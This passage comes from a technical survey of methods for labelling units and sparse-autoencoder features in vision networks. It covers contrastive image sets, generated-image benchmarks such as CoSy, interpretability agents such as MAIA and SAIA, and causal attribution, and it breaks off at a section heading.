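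To test it, Dunlap and colleagues put together 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. For each of 150 pairs, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that differ in one respect, and a web search supplied 100 images for each sentence. An easy pair is dogs versus cats playing in a park, a medium one is SUVs versus sedans on a road, and a hard one is people practising yoga versus meditating in the mountains. The other 37 pairs compare ordinary ImageNet images with altered or artistic versions, such as sketches.

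GPT-4 marked the answers and gave half marks for a description that was too broad or too narrow. The example in its instructions happens to be dogs in the snow, for which "animals in the snow" earns half. These are the average marks:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | ImageNet versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 88% | 75% | 61% | 78% |
| Best of the first five answers | 99% | 86% | 80% | 96% |

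VisDiff's first answers average about 75% over all 187 pairs. Human annotators wrote down the intended difference 76% of the time, so VisDiff is probably not far behind people. The comparison is rough because the annotators could give several answers and the scoring includes half marks.

Without the ranking stage, scores on the hard pairs fell to 54% for the first answer and 68% for the best of five. The evidence for using captions is less clear. Dunlap and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4V all 40 sampled images in one grid, which worked better than captions on the easy pairs (95%) but slightly worse on the hard ones (57%). They suggest that a grid of so many images loses visual detail. Captions lose detail too, and they missed the difference between buttercream and fondant cupcakes.

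VisDiff also tolerates some mixing between the two sets, which is useful because real contrasting sets are rarely separated perfectly. When Dunlap and colleagues swapped 30% of the images between the two sets of each hard pair, VisDiff's score for its first answer fell from 63% to 49%.

All of this assumes that set B is already a good comparison. The hard pairs differ in only one respect because GPT-4 designed them that way. If set A were the web feature's top images and set B were random photographs, "spider", "web" and "spider on a web" would all describe A much better than B, and VisDiff would have little basis for ranking the right one first. Its ranking can also favour labels that are too specific. For birds and airplanes in the sky, "seagulls in flight" scored higher than "birds in flight".

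### Deleting the words that both sets share

FALCON finds the second set automatically. Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, designed it to describe units in the final layer of vision models. It begins by cropping each exemplar to the active region and finding the five captions that match the crop best in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web. It then splits these captions into words and short phrases, and scores each word:

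word score = average, over the exemplars, of the best CLIP match among the image's captions that contain the word

An image counts as zero for a word if none of its five captions contains that word. One unit's exemplars show komondors, large white dogs with coats like mops. The highest-scoring words for this unit were "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). A method that reported only the highest-scoring word would label the unit "white".

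FALCON next looks for images that activate the unit less than average but produce a similar response in the rest of the layer. It takes the inner product of the other units' activations with their average over the exemplars, and requires the result to be at least 0.7. FALCON therefore measures similarity using the studied model's own activations, which makes sense if the aim is to isolate what one unit adds to the others.

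FALCON also extracts words from these contrasting images and deletes those words from the list. For the komondor unit, it deleted "white" and "dog" and kept "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". For another unit, the contrasting images showed similar vehicles, and the remaining words included "ambulance" and "side". Kalibhat and colleagues conclude that this unit responds to emergency vehicles seen from the side.

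Bouanani and colleagues call this subtraction brittle because FALCON either keeps a word or deletes it, even when the word is only partly relevant. The threshold makes this worse, because FALCON accepts any word that scores at least 0.08 and appears to apply the same rule to contrasting images. If a typical caption has a match score of about 0.3 with its image, FALCON would delete a word that appears in the captions of only about a quarter of the contrasting images, even if the word describes every exemplar.

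Deleting words works especially poorly when a unit responds to a combination of concepts. Suppose a unit is active only when a dog and snow appear together, and its contrasting images include dogs on grass and empty ski slopes. FALCON would delete both "dog" and "snow", and might keep only incidental words such as "collar". It can also delete too little, since removing "spider" leaves "tarantula" in place.

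In a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk covering 115 units, people chose FALCON's words as the best description 86% of the time, compared with 13% for MILAN and 0.1% for Network Dissection. However, the question favoured FALCON. People saw the exemplars and the contrasting images and chose the description that fitted only the exemplars, and FALCON was the only method that had used the contrasting images.

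FALCON also applies to few individual units, because it needs more than ten images that activate the unit very strongly. Kalibhat and colleagues found that the share of units meeting this condition ranged from 0.7% to 26% in seven ResNet-50 models trained in different ways.

### A contrasting image for every exemplar

Bouanani and colleagues also use contrasting images, but without the word lists. For each top image, they choose the closest image in the vector space of a CLIP-type model from all those in the probing dataset that activate the unit less than its mean activation. For the web feature, the contrasting images showed spiders and insects without webs.

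The rule always returns an image, even if the dataset contains nothing very similar. It can also allow images that partly activate the unit. A channel in a convolutional network may be moderately active on many images, so an image with activation just below the mean could still contain some of what the channel responds to. This is less of a problem for an SAE feature, which is zero on most images, so its mean is low and it must be almost inactive on any contrasting image.

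They use the pairs first to write candidate labels. A VLM gets two 3×3 grids, one with a unit's nine top images and one with their contrasting images. The prompt asks for three concepts, of at most four words each, that are present in all the images of the first grid and absent from those of the second. (One of the prompts that Gu and colleagues use is similar. It pairs top images with low-activating ones and asks what consistently distinguishes them.)

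Bouanani and colleagues compared a prompt that showed two grids, one of the top images and one of similar images that do not activate the feature, with a prompt that showed only the top images. They tested 200 SAE features with several sizes of the InternVL3 and InternVL3.5 models. On average, the 600 candidate labels included 529 distinct labels with two grids and 390 with one. For one feature, the top images showed women in various settings and the contrasting images mostly showed men. With both grids, the labels consistently named women instead of more general human activities.

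More varied labels aren't necessarily more accurate, since random phrases would be even more varied. But the correlation between the labelled concept and the feature's activation also rose significantly for every VLM except one. InternVL3 with 38 billion parameters had the largest gain, at over 18%. Bouanani and colleagues suggest that larger VLMs benefit most from the contrast.

### Removing what the two images share

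The second use of the pairs is to choose between candidates. Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP) extends SemanticLens, which averages the vectors of the top images and picks the closest text. Before averaging, CSP adjusts each top image's vector:

v = φ⁺ − γ⟨φ⁺, φ⁻⟩φ⁻

Here φ⁺ is the vector of the top image and φ⁻ the vector of its contrasting image, both of length 1. The inner product ⟨φ⁺, φ⁻⟩ measures how much of φ⁺ points in the direction of φ⁻. It is 1 if they have the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Multiplying it by φ⁻ gives the part of φ⁺ that lies along φ⁻. CSP removes a fraction γ of this part, from none of it at γ = 0 to all of it at γ = 1.

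For example, let "web" and "spider" be vectors of length 1 at right angles. Suppose that the top image is φ⁺ = 0.6 web + 0.8 spider, because the spider is more prominent, and that the contrasting image is simply φ⁻ = spider. The inner product is then 0.8, so

v = 0.6 web + 0.8 (1 − γ) spider

A label's score is the inner product of its text vector with v. The table also includes the label "spider on a web", on the assumption that its text vector lies halfway between the other two:

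| γ | spider | web | spider on a web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

If the list contains only "spider" and "web", they tie at γ = 0.25, and the label has changed from "spider" to "web" by γ = 0.5. If "spider on a web" is also on the list, it scores highest until γ reaches about 0.69. A weak subtraction can therefore replace a spurious label with one that is too specific.

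CSP does this for 30 pairs and adds up the adjusted vectors, giving more weight to the images that activate the unit most. Working pair by pair helps with combinations. For the unit that needs both a dog and snow, φ⁺ = 0.6 snow + 0.8 dog. If half of the contrasting images show only a dog and half show only snow, then at γ = 1 the first kind of pair leaves 0.6 snow and the second leaves 0.8 dog. Their average, 0.3 snow + 0.4 dog, is closer to "dog on snow" than to either word alone, whereas FALCON would have deleted both words.

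This works only if the contrasting images vary. If they all show dogs on grass, CSP reduces the correct label "dog in snow" to "snow", which is too general. Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge this risk for a unit that responds to a cat in a carton, where using only images of cats for contrast would produce the label "carton".

### How much the contrast helps

The scores below come from Bouanani and colleagues' study that added a VLM's phrases to the ImageNet-21k class names, but for these scores the methods chose from the class names alone. The four models are two ResNets and two SAEs trained on a CLIP model. The percentages are again generated-image scores, as a share of each unit's maximum activation. The last column gives the average correlation, over held-out real images, between the unit's activation and a CLIP-type model's estimate of how well the label fits.

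| Method | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | SAE (top-k) | SAE (standard) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 35.3% | 28.2% | 50.4% | 29.0% | 0.233 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 36.2% | 31.1% | 53.2% | 33.4% | 0.237 |
| Linear Explanations | 34.6% | 31.0% | 53.7% | 29.2% | 0.276 |
| CSP, γ = 1 | 37.1% | 34.4% | 57.2% | 34.7% | 0.242 |

CSP has the highest generated-image score for every model. Its score is on average 14% higher than that of SemanticLens, 11% higher than that of Linear Explanations and 6% higher than that of CLIP-Dissect. These averages include the tests with phrases written by a VLM.

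CSP's correlations are less impressive, clearly behind those of Linear Explanations and barely better than those of SemanticLens. Linear Explanations does better partly because it fits its labels to activations over the whole dataset, using the same kind of estimate that the correlation uses. The result also makes sense because CSP starts from the 30 images that activate the unit most and looks for what distinguishes them from their neighbours. That should find something that activates the unit strongly, but not necessarily everything that activates it moderately.

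Simpler kinds of subtraction don't work as well. Bouanani and colleagues tried subtracting the average vector of the contrasting images from that of the top images, which scored 28.4% on ResNet-50, almost the same as SemanticLens. Subtracting each label's match with the contrasting images from its match with the top images scored 29.6%. A plain difference removes the whole contrasting vector, including things that the top images never contained, whereas CSP removes only as much of it as each top image shares. Dunlap and colleagues had found a related problem when they generated descriptions from the difference between two average vectors. This worked fairly well for sketches and photographs, since subtracting an object from a sketch of it leaves "sketch". But it scored only 12% on the hard pairs, and they point out that a difference such as "cat" minus "dog" has no particular meaning.

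Candidate phrases written from both grids raised the generated-image scores by 10% on average, compared with 8% for phrases written from top images alone. They weren't always better. For ResNet-101, for example, Linear Explanations scored 36.9% with phrases from both grids and 38.5% with phrases from top images alone.

One SAE feature closely resembles the example of dogs on snow. When the added phrases came only from the top images, CSP labeled the feature "animals in snow", and pictures matching that label activated it at 73% of its maximum. With phrases from both grids, CSP labeled it "snow-covered ground", which reached 93%. Linear Explanations also switched from "snow landscape" to "snow-covered ground". SemanticLens's labels included "sled dog", which reached only 26%. Animals were evidently not necessary to activate the feature, although they were common enough in the top images for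 two methods to include them in their labels.

### When the images share the concept itself

CSP can also make a correct label worse. One SAE feature responds to elephants, and the methods that use only top images labelled it correctly, but CSP with γ = 1 labelled it "elephant tree", a plant.

The contrasting images showed other animals in the same habitat. Subtracting everything the images shared usefully removed the habitat, but it also removed what elephants have in common with other animals. The vector for the word "elephant" includes that part, so the label's score fell. The name of the plant probably ranked first because it contains the word "elephant" without referring to an animal. With γ = 0.5, CSP chose "African elephant".

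For the web feature, the shared part was a spider, which is unrelated to what activates the feature, while for the elephant feature it belonged to the concept itself. The formula treats both cases the same way because it only uses how similar the images are, not what makes them similar.

A high γ removes more when the pairs are more similar. If a top image and its contrasting image have an inner product of 0.96, full subtraction leaves a vector of length √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28. Most of what remains may be accidental differences between the two photographs, such as lighting or viewpoint. A γ of 0.5 leaves the same remainder plus half of the shared part (length 0.48).

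### Skin lesions

An inner product of 0.96 is realistic, since it was the average similarity between the top and contrasting sets when Bouanani and colleagues labelled 64 SAE features of a model for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. Close-up photographs of skin lesions look much more alike than photographs of webs and elephants do. Bouanani and colleagues had no suitable generator for such images, so they measured only the correlation between labels and activations, using a dermatology model to estimate how well each label fitted. The labels were eight diagnoses plus phrases that GPT-5.2 wrote from the top images alone or from both sets.

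| Method | Diagnoses only | With phrases from top images | With phrases from both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.215 | 0.228 | 0.229 |
| SemanticLens | 0.183 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| Linear Explanations | 0.140 | 0.129 | 0.185 |
| CSP, γ = 1 | 0.122 | 0.181 | 0.216 |
| CSP, γ = 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.216 | 0.253 |

CSP with γ = 0.5 and phrases from both the top and contrasting images scored highest, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was only about as large as the standard error of either score. Taking phrases from both sets instead of only the top images clearly improved SemanticLens and Linear Explanations but made no difference to CLIP-Dissect.

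When the only available labels were the eight diagnoses, CSP did worse than SemanticLens at every γ that Bouanani and colleagues tried. This is probably because similar lesions often differ in something other than diagnosis. For example, one feature responded to streaks in fingernails or toenails. Several methods labelled it "trichoscopic close-up", after the imaging technique visible in its top images. The contrasting images used the same technique, and CSP instead chose "longitudinal nail streaks", which none of the eight diagnoses could have expressed.

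### Choosing how much to subtract

The best γ depends on the images. In this table, γ = 0 is SemanticLens, and the skin-lesion results use the phrases from both sets:

| γ | ResNet-50, generated images | SAE (top-k), generated images | Skin lesions, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.2% | 50.4% | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 31.2% | 57.3% | 0.253 |
| 0.9 | 33.6% | 58.4% | 0.239 |
| 1 | 34.4% | 57.2% | 0.216 |

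On average, removing all or nearly all of the shared part worked best for ordinary photographs, and removing half worked best for skin lesions. A low γ leaves more of the spider in the web feature's vector, while a high γ removes more of the animal from the elephant feature's vector. Because the results are averaged over many units, a γ that works well for a model can still be wrong for one of its units. The elephant feature, for example, came from the same SAE whose scores peaked at γ = 0.9.

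Bouanani and colleagues have no principled way to choose γ and suggest calibrating it on held-out images. They also suggest generating contrasting images when the dataset has no good ones. For example, if every spider photograph in the dataset included a web, no value of γ could separate spiders from webs.

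## Testing a label on generated and edited images

Even if every spider photograph in the probing dataset includes a web, a text-to-image model can generate a picture of a spider without one. This picture should activate the unit if the right label is "spider", but not if it is "web". Running the picture through the network shows which label better predicts the unit's response.

For the ten photographs of dogs on snow, useful test images would be an empty ski slope and a dog on a sofa. The test needs only the text of a label and the unit's activations, so it works for labels from captioning models, word lists or people.

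### Choosing between five candidates

Describe-and-Dissect uses generated pictures in its last step, after the language model has turned the captions into five candidate labels. Bai and colleagues have Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, draw ten pictures for each candidate. They rank all 50 pictures by how strongly they activate the unit, and then score each candidate:

score = (5 − place) × similarity

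The method orders candidates by the average squared rank of their five best pictures, lowest first. A CLIP-type model estimates the similarity between a candidate's pictures and the unit's real top images.

Suppose the unit responds to snow, and the candidates include "snow" and "dogs in snow". The best pictures of plain snow have ranks 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and the best pictures of dogs in snow have ranks 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The mean squared ranks are 20.6 and 56.4, so "snow" comes first and "dogs in snow" second. If the pictures' similarities to the exemplars are 0.70 and 0.80, "snow" scores 2.8 and "dogs in snow" scores 2.4, so "snow" wins. But if the similarities are 0.60 and 0.85, "dogs in snow" wins with 2.55 to 2.4, because its pictures look more like the exemplars. The similarity factor can therefore bring back the bias that the generated pictures were supposed to remove.

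Bai and colleagues tested the selection step on 200 units from four layers of ResNet-50, with two human ratings per unit. The average rating was 3.84 out of 5 when they used the first candidate and 3.97 when they used the selected one. Selection made no difference in the first layer (3.54 both times), where the candidates may have been similar. The largest gain was in the third layer, from 4.00 to 4.24.

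A gain of 0.13 is small, and with a few hundred ratings it could be partly chance. But the raters presumably judged the labels against the units' top images, as in the main human study, which would understate the benefit.

### A benchmark for labels from any method

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, turned the same idea into a benchmark. An image generator, usually Stable Diffusion XL, draws a set of pictures from a label. The unit's mean activation on each picture is then compared with its mean activations on a control set of real photographs, using two scores. One is AUC, which works as in INVERT but compares generated pictures with control photographs. The other is the *mean activation difference* (MAD):

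MAD = (mean for generated pictures − mean for control photographs) / standard deviation for control photographs

If a unit averages 1.0 on the control photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 3.0 on the generated pictures, the MAD is 4. AUC stops rising once every generated picture scores higher than every photograph, but MAD keeps growing as the gap between the averages widens.

Other studies use variants of these scores. Bouanani and colleagues, for example, report the share of maximum activation. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) instead measures the share of generated pictures that strongly activate the unit, which helps detect a label whose average is high only because of a few pictures.

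Kopf and colleagues checked that correct labels for output units score much higher than random ones, and then compared three methods on 50 units from a late layer of each of six models. The table gives the AUC for four of the models, with the MAD in brackets:

| Model and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 (−0.08) | 0.95 (4.98) | 0.96 (4.62) |
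| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 (0.12) | 0.78 (1.29) | 0.89 (1.67) |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 (0.37) | 0.95 (4.59) | 0.73 (2.70) |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 (1.11) | 0.92 (3.73) | 0.94 (3.54) |

INVERT usually has the highest AUC, but it chooses its labels by AUC on real images. On MAD, CLIP-Dissect is ahead in five of the six models.

MILAN scores close to chance everywhere, partly because its labels include "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", which a generator can hardly draw. Kopf and colleagues reply that a good explanation should be easy to understand anyway. This is fair for "nothing" but less so for "white areas", since some units do respond to white backgrounds. A correct label for such a unit could get a low score because of the generator.

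The same problem makes another of their findings harder to interpret. In ResNet-18, all the methods they tested scored lower in earlier layers. The labels may well be worse there, but edges and textures are also harder to generate on request than objects.

### Using activations to find better labels

Describe-and-Dissect draws its pictures only after it has settled on five candidates, so it can't recover if all five are wrong. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, use the activations to guide the search for new candidates. Their method starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. It then repeats three steps ten times:

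1. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new label.
2. An image generator draws five pictures of it.
3. The unit's mean activation on the pictures becomes the label's score and goes on the scoreboard.

At the end, the language model proposes a broader label based on the top three, and the method selects the label with the highest score. The language model never receives any images. For one unit, the search moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting", and the broader proposal was "physical exercise".

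Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with three other methods on 100 units in each model. They also measured the correlation between labels and activations, as Bouanani and colleagues did, using SigLIP to estimate how well each label fits. These are the results for two versions of ResNet-50:

| Method | AUC, ImageNet | Correlation, ImageNet | AUC, Places365 | Correlation, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
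| LINE | 0.97 | 0.081 | 0.94 | 0.036 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.87 | 0.033 | 0.89 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.88 | 0.048 | 0.84 | 0.016 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.85 | 0.066 | 0.84 | 0.057 |

LINE's lead on AUC is expected, because it selects labels by nearly the same measurement. Its lead is less consistent on the correlations, where Describe-and-Dissect does better on the Places365 model.

All of the correlations are also very low. SigLIP's errors probably contribute, but a label can have a high AUC and a low correlation if it names only a small part of what activates the unit. Suppose a unit responds to all vehicles. Pictures of ambulances will activate it more than most random photographs do, so "ambulance" gets a high AUC, but its correlation can be low because cars and buses activate the unit too.

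The scores also depend on the set-up. For the same layer of the ImageNet ResNet-50, INVERT's AUC was 0.96 in Kopf and colleagues' study and 0.88 in this one, so it's risky to compare scores across papers.

### MAIA

LINE always runs the same experiment. An interpretability agent can decide for itself which experiment to run next. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built one called MAIA from GPT-4V, which writes short Python programs and reads their results. The programs can do four main things:

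- fetch the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate a unit most
- generate new images from prompts
- edit an existing image according to an instruction
- have a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which doesn't know MAIA's current hypothesis, describe images or summarise what they share

MAIA often starts with the photographs that activate a unit most, proposes some explanations, and then generates images to test them. For example, to see whether a unit responds to a bow tie in any context, it generated an image of a pet wearing a bow tie and another of a child wearing one.

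Editing gives a cleaner comparison than generating a new image. In one experiment, MAIA added antelope horns to an image of a horse. If the activation rises, the horns are the likely cause, because little else in the image has changed. Separately generated pictures of a horse and an antelope would also differ in background, pose and lighting.

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 units in each of ResNet-152, DINO and a CLIP image encoder. They compared its labels with MILAN's and, for a quarter of the units, with labels from human experts who had the same tools. For each label, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for unrelated images. They pooled the prompts from all three sources, and another copy of GPT-4 picked the seven that best fitted each label and the seven that fitted it least. DALL-E 3 generated the images.

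Pooling the methods' prompts helps catch incomplete labels. Suppose a unit responds to trains and dogs, but one method labels it "trains". If another method contributed prompts about dogs, some of the dog images may be among those that should not activate the unit if the label is right. Their high activations then count against the label. If no method contributed prompts about dogs, the test won't show that the label is incomplete.

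MAIA's labels predicted activations better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as well as the experts' labels. MILAN did poorly in CoSy, so the comparison with experts is more impressive than the one with MILAN. Rott Shaham and colleagues still found that MAIA needs human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions drawn from too few images.

### SAIA

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet that tests its own conclusion before accepting it. SAIA looks for attributes that raise or lower a model's score for an object, such as "teddy bear". One run went roughly as follows.

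1. **Explore.** SAIA looked for patterns in the classifier's scores for teddy bears, using tools much like MAIA's to find, generate and edit images.
2. **Conclude.** It decided that the classifier prefers teddy bears in educational settings.
3. **Predict.** A separate copy of Claude wrote ten prompts for pictures that should score highly if this was right, and ten for pictures that should not. All twenty prompts included a teddy bear, so the bear itself couldn't explain a difference.
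4. **Compare.** The highest scores went to pictures of a child interacting with the bear, and not to educational settings in general.
5. **Revise.** SAIA started a new round of experiments with child interaction as a hypothesis.

SAIA stops when the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, or after ten rounds. Most runs took two to four.

To check whether the agent's conclusions are correct, Li and colleagues built 130 models that score images by known rules of 18 types. Each model combines an object detector with a second detector for an attribute, such as a beach background or a particular colour, and gives a lower score when the object appears without the attribute. If a model combines a bird detector with a beach detector, the agent should discover that birds on beaches score higher than birds elsewhere.

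Li and colleagues compared SAIA with a MAIA-style agent that had the same tools and language model, with the best of ten runs of that agent, and with a MILAN-style method that used only the top-scoring images. SAIA's conclusions predicted the models' scores best and improved over successive rounds. This measure closely resembles SAIA's check for when to stop, which gives SAIA an advantage. GPT-4 also judged which conclusion was closer to the true preference. For models with a strong preference, it chose SAIA's over each alternative in about 60% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. Self-reflection evidently helps, but the gain is moderate when measured by GPT-4's judgments, which are more independent of SAIA's method.

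Ten other models had two preferences each. Five gave their full score only if both attributes were present, as in a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA found both attributes for four of these models. The other five gave their full score if either attribute was present, and SAIA found both for only one of them. The MAIA-style agent never found both. Five models of each type are too few for precise rates, but a plausible reason for the difference is that when either attribute is enough for a high score, an agent that has found one can make successful predictions and stop. For the model that gave high scores to wooden benches or benches on a beach, SAIA concluded that the preference was for "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings".

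### The cost of experiments

An agent calls a large model many times for each unit. In their 2025 crowd-sourced comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues spent about $65 to $116 per hundred neurons running MAIA with GPT-4o, including repeat runs for neurons where it failed. At that rate, labelling the 32,000 features that Fel and colleagues extracted from DINOv2 would cost roughly $21,000 to $37,000. A full ten-round run of SAIA costs about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes.

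Newer versions can run on local models, which avoids the fees but still takes computing time. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) use MAIA with local VLMs and 25 rounds of experiments. They first reduce a large set of SAE features to the few dozen that a classification task needs, because they consider naming the full set this way too resource-intensive. They also recommend that a person check the names, which is realistic for a few dozen features but not for thousands.

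### Neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, applied the same procedure to biological neurons in the macaque visual cortex, both in V1, which processes simple patterns, and in V4, a later area. All of the responses came from *digital twins*, networks trained on recordings from real neurons to predict how each would respond to a new image. No monkeys were shown the generated pictures.

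For each neuron, Lad and colleagues used its digital twin to predict activations for 1.2 million ImageNet images, then selected the 15 images with the highest predictions and the 15 with the lowest. Google's VLM Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a long caption for each selected image, then turned the captions into a description of what activates the neuron and what suppresses it. The prompts asked for concrete visual detail, such as "a glossy, dark spherical form" where an ordinary caption would mention an eye. An image generator drew new pictures from the description, and the digital twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

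The descriptions usually captured what should be in the picture better than where it should be, or at what size and angle. Lad and colleagues therefore shifted, scaled and rotated each picture to find the strongest predicted response, and did the same with random images for comparison. The table gives the share of neurons for which the best picture passed each threshold, relative to the predicted responses to ImageNet:

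| Area and goal | Threshold | Pictures from the description | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activate | above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, activate | above 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppress | below 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, activate | above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppress | below 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The large gap between the last two columns shows that the descriptions contain information about the neurons, as the digital twins model them. But the thresholds are easier to reach than they sound, because about 60,000 of the 1.2 million images are above the 95th percentile, and only one picture per neuron had to score that high. The study also includes only neurons that the digital twins predicted well, which were 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4.

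Suppression in V1 was harder to put into words. Lad and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Many different patterns may suppress the same V1 neuron, so one description can't cover them, or language and image generators may be too imprecise for properties such as exact orientation. Imprecision alone doesn't easily explain why activation worked so well in V1. The rotation and scaling may have helped with activation, since a picture of stripes needs only the right angle and width to activate many V1 neurons.

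Lad and colleagues also warn that every stage of their procedure involves ImageNet-like photographs. The VLM, the image generator and the digital twins may all work best on the same familiar features, which would make the descriptions look more accurate than they are. Random images go through the same digital twins, so this can't explain the whole gap, but the descriptions may be less accurate for other kinds of image.

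### What generated pictures add, omit and change

An image generator fills in details that the prompt leaves out, usually with typical ones. Li and colleagues noticed that their generator almost always drew a man when the prompt asked for "a person wearing a tie". A tie detector that relies on the presence of a man will score highly on these images, so "tie" will look like a complete explanation. Images of "snow" may also include pine trees, and the label "snow" would then seem correct for a unit that responds to pine trees.

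An agent can sometimes work around badly drawn images. Li and colleagues rewrote SAIA's prompts to vary the share of people who were men from 0% to 100%. SAIA found the tie detector's bias toward men every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men. In another test, they replaced half of the prompts with empty text. SAIA noticed the problem in 80% of those cases and often responded by editing a real photograph. Fixed procedures such as CoSy and Describe-and-Dissect have no comparable step, so a badly drawn image lowers the label's score.

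Generators are more likely to fail on unusual requests, which are often the most informative because they separate things that normally occur together. They may also have been trained on few images of specialised subjects, such as skin lesions.

Even well-drawn pictures differ from the photographs a network was trained on, and this can change the size of an effect. SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on laboratories to recognise scientists, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Li and colleagues checked five such findings on real photographs. The table gives the average score with and without the attribute in question:

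| Object | Generated, with / without | Real, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| teacher (CLIP) | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| scientist (CLIP) | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| wine glass (CLIP) | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| biker (YOLOv8) | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| pedestrian (YOLOv8) | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The direction of the difference is the same in all five cases, which Li and colleagues consider strong support for using generated images. The sizes agree much less well. On real photographs, the differences for CLIP shrink, almost to nothing for wine glasses, while those for YOLOv8 grow a lot. Real photographs with and without a crosswalk probably differ in other ways too, such as how large the pedestrians are, so neither column gives the exact effect of the attribute.

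Better image generators wouldn't help detect labels that are too specific. If a unit responds to snow, images generated from the label "dog on snow" will still activate it strongly. Only an image that the label doesn't describe, such as an empty ski slope, can show that the dog is unnecessary.

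## Checking a label by intervening in the network

Generated and edited images change a network's input. Researchers can also trace a unit's activation back to the image to find which part caused it, or change activations inside the network to see how they affect the model's output. Exemplar images can't provide either kind of information.

### The active patch may not be the cause

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes separate activations for each patch. In every layer, attention adds information from other patches to each patch's activations. After several layers, the activations at a patch of snow may depend mostly on a dog elsewhere in the photograph. An activation mask would then cover the snow, although the dog caused the activation.

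Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed this movement of information in a transformer trained to count black shapes. They ran it on an image with two shapes and on a copy with one of them removed. The remaining shape looked the same in both images, but when they copied its middle-layer activations from the two-shape image into the one-shape image, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. Those activations evidently carried information about the rest of the image. With more shapes, the copied activations moved the answer toward the full count, but often not all the way.

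*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) introduces CaFE, a method for finding the patches that cause an SAE feature to activate. CaFE starts from the feature's activation at one patch and works backwards through the network to estimate how much each patch of the input image contributed to it. Han and colleagues tried several ways of estimating these contributions, and AttnLRP, which follows the attention connections, worked best. They call the patches that contributed most the feature's effective receptive field.

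One feature, which Han and colleagues name "Despair", is most active at a patch of floor in the background of an image. CaFE attributes this activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the image. They report that the feature activates only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. A VLM shown only the active patch could describe only the floor.

To test the method more generally, they started with a blank image and added patches from the original in order of credit, measuring how quickly the feature's activation returned. For comparison, they also added patches in order of how active the feature was at each one. Ordering by credit recovered the activation much faster across the layers they tested, and it helped modestly even for features that are active at the patches that cause them. Mostly blank images are unusual inputs, but both orderings use them.

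Han and colleagues also looked through the first 100 features in each layer of a CLIP model and counted those whose most active patches didn't match their causes. There were few before layer 9, and all were active only at the class token, an extra position that collects information about the whole image. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22, a rough figure because it comes from 100 features and from judgments that Han and colleagues call subjective. These counts suggest that masks and crops are reasonable for most features but misleading for a noticeable minority in late layers.

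CaFE finds the cause but doesn't name it. Someone still has to decide whether the highlighted pills mean "pills", "medicine" or "despair".

### Causes that are missing from the image

Attribution can only give credit to something in the image. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies units that become more active when a concept is absent. A unit can behave this way if it has a positive connection to one concept and a negative connection to another. For example, a unit could respond to snow unless there are people in the picture. The label "snow" would correctly describe its top images, which would all show snow without people, but it would leave out that people suppress the unit.

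Running attribution on the top images doesn't help, because they contain no people. Hesse and colleagues therefore also run it on images from other classes, where the suppressing concept is present and gets a negative score, and search for images that minimize the activation. In one of their examples, a classifier's output for "Irish setter" partly depends on the absence of other breeds' snouts.

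They point out that many networks set negative activations to zero, which hides this effect from methods that use only the final activations. A photograph that strongly suppresses a unit and one that is irrelevant to it both give an activation of zero. This limits Linear Explanations, even though that method uses the whole range of activations.

The "Elsewhere" features that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2 have both problems, because the patch that matters is one where the feature is inactive.

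### Switching a feature on

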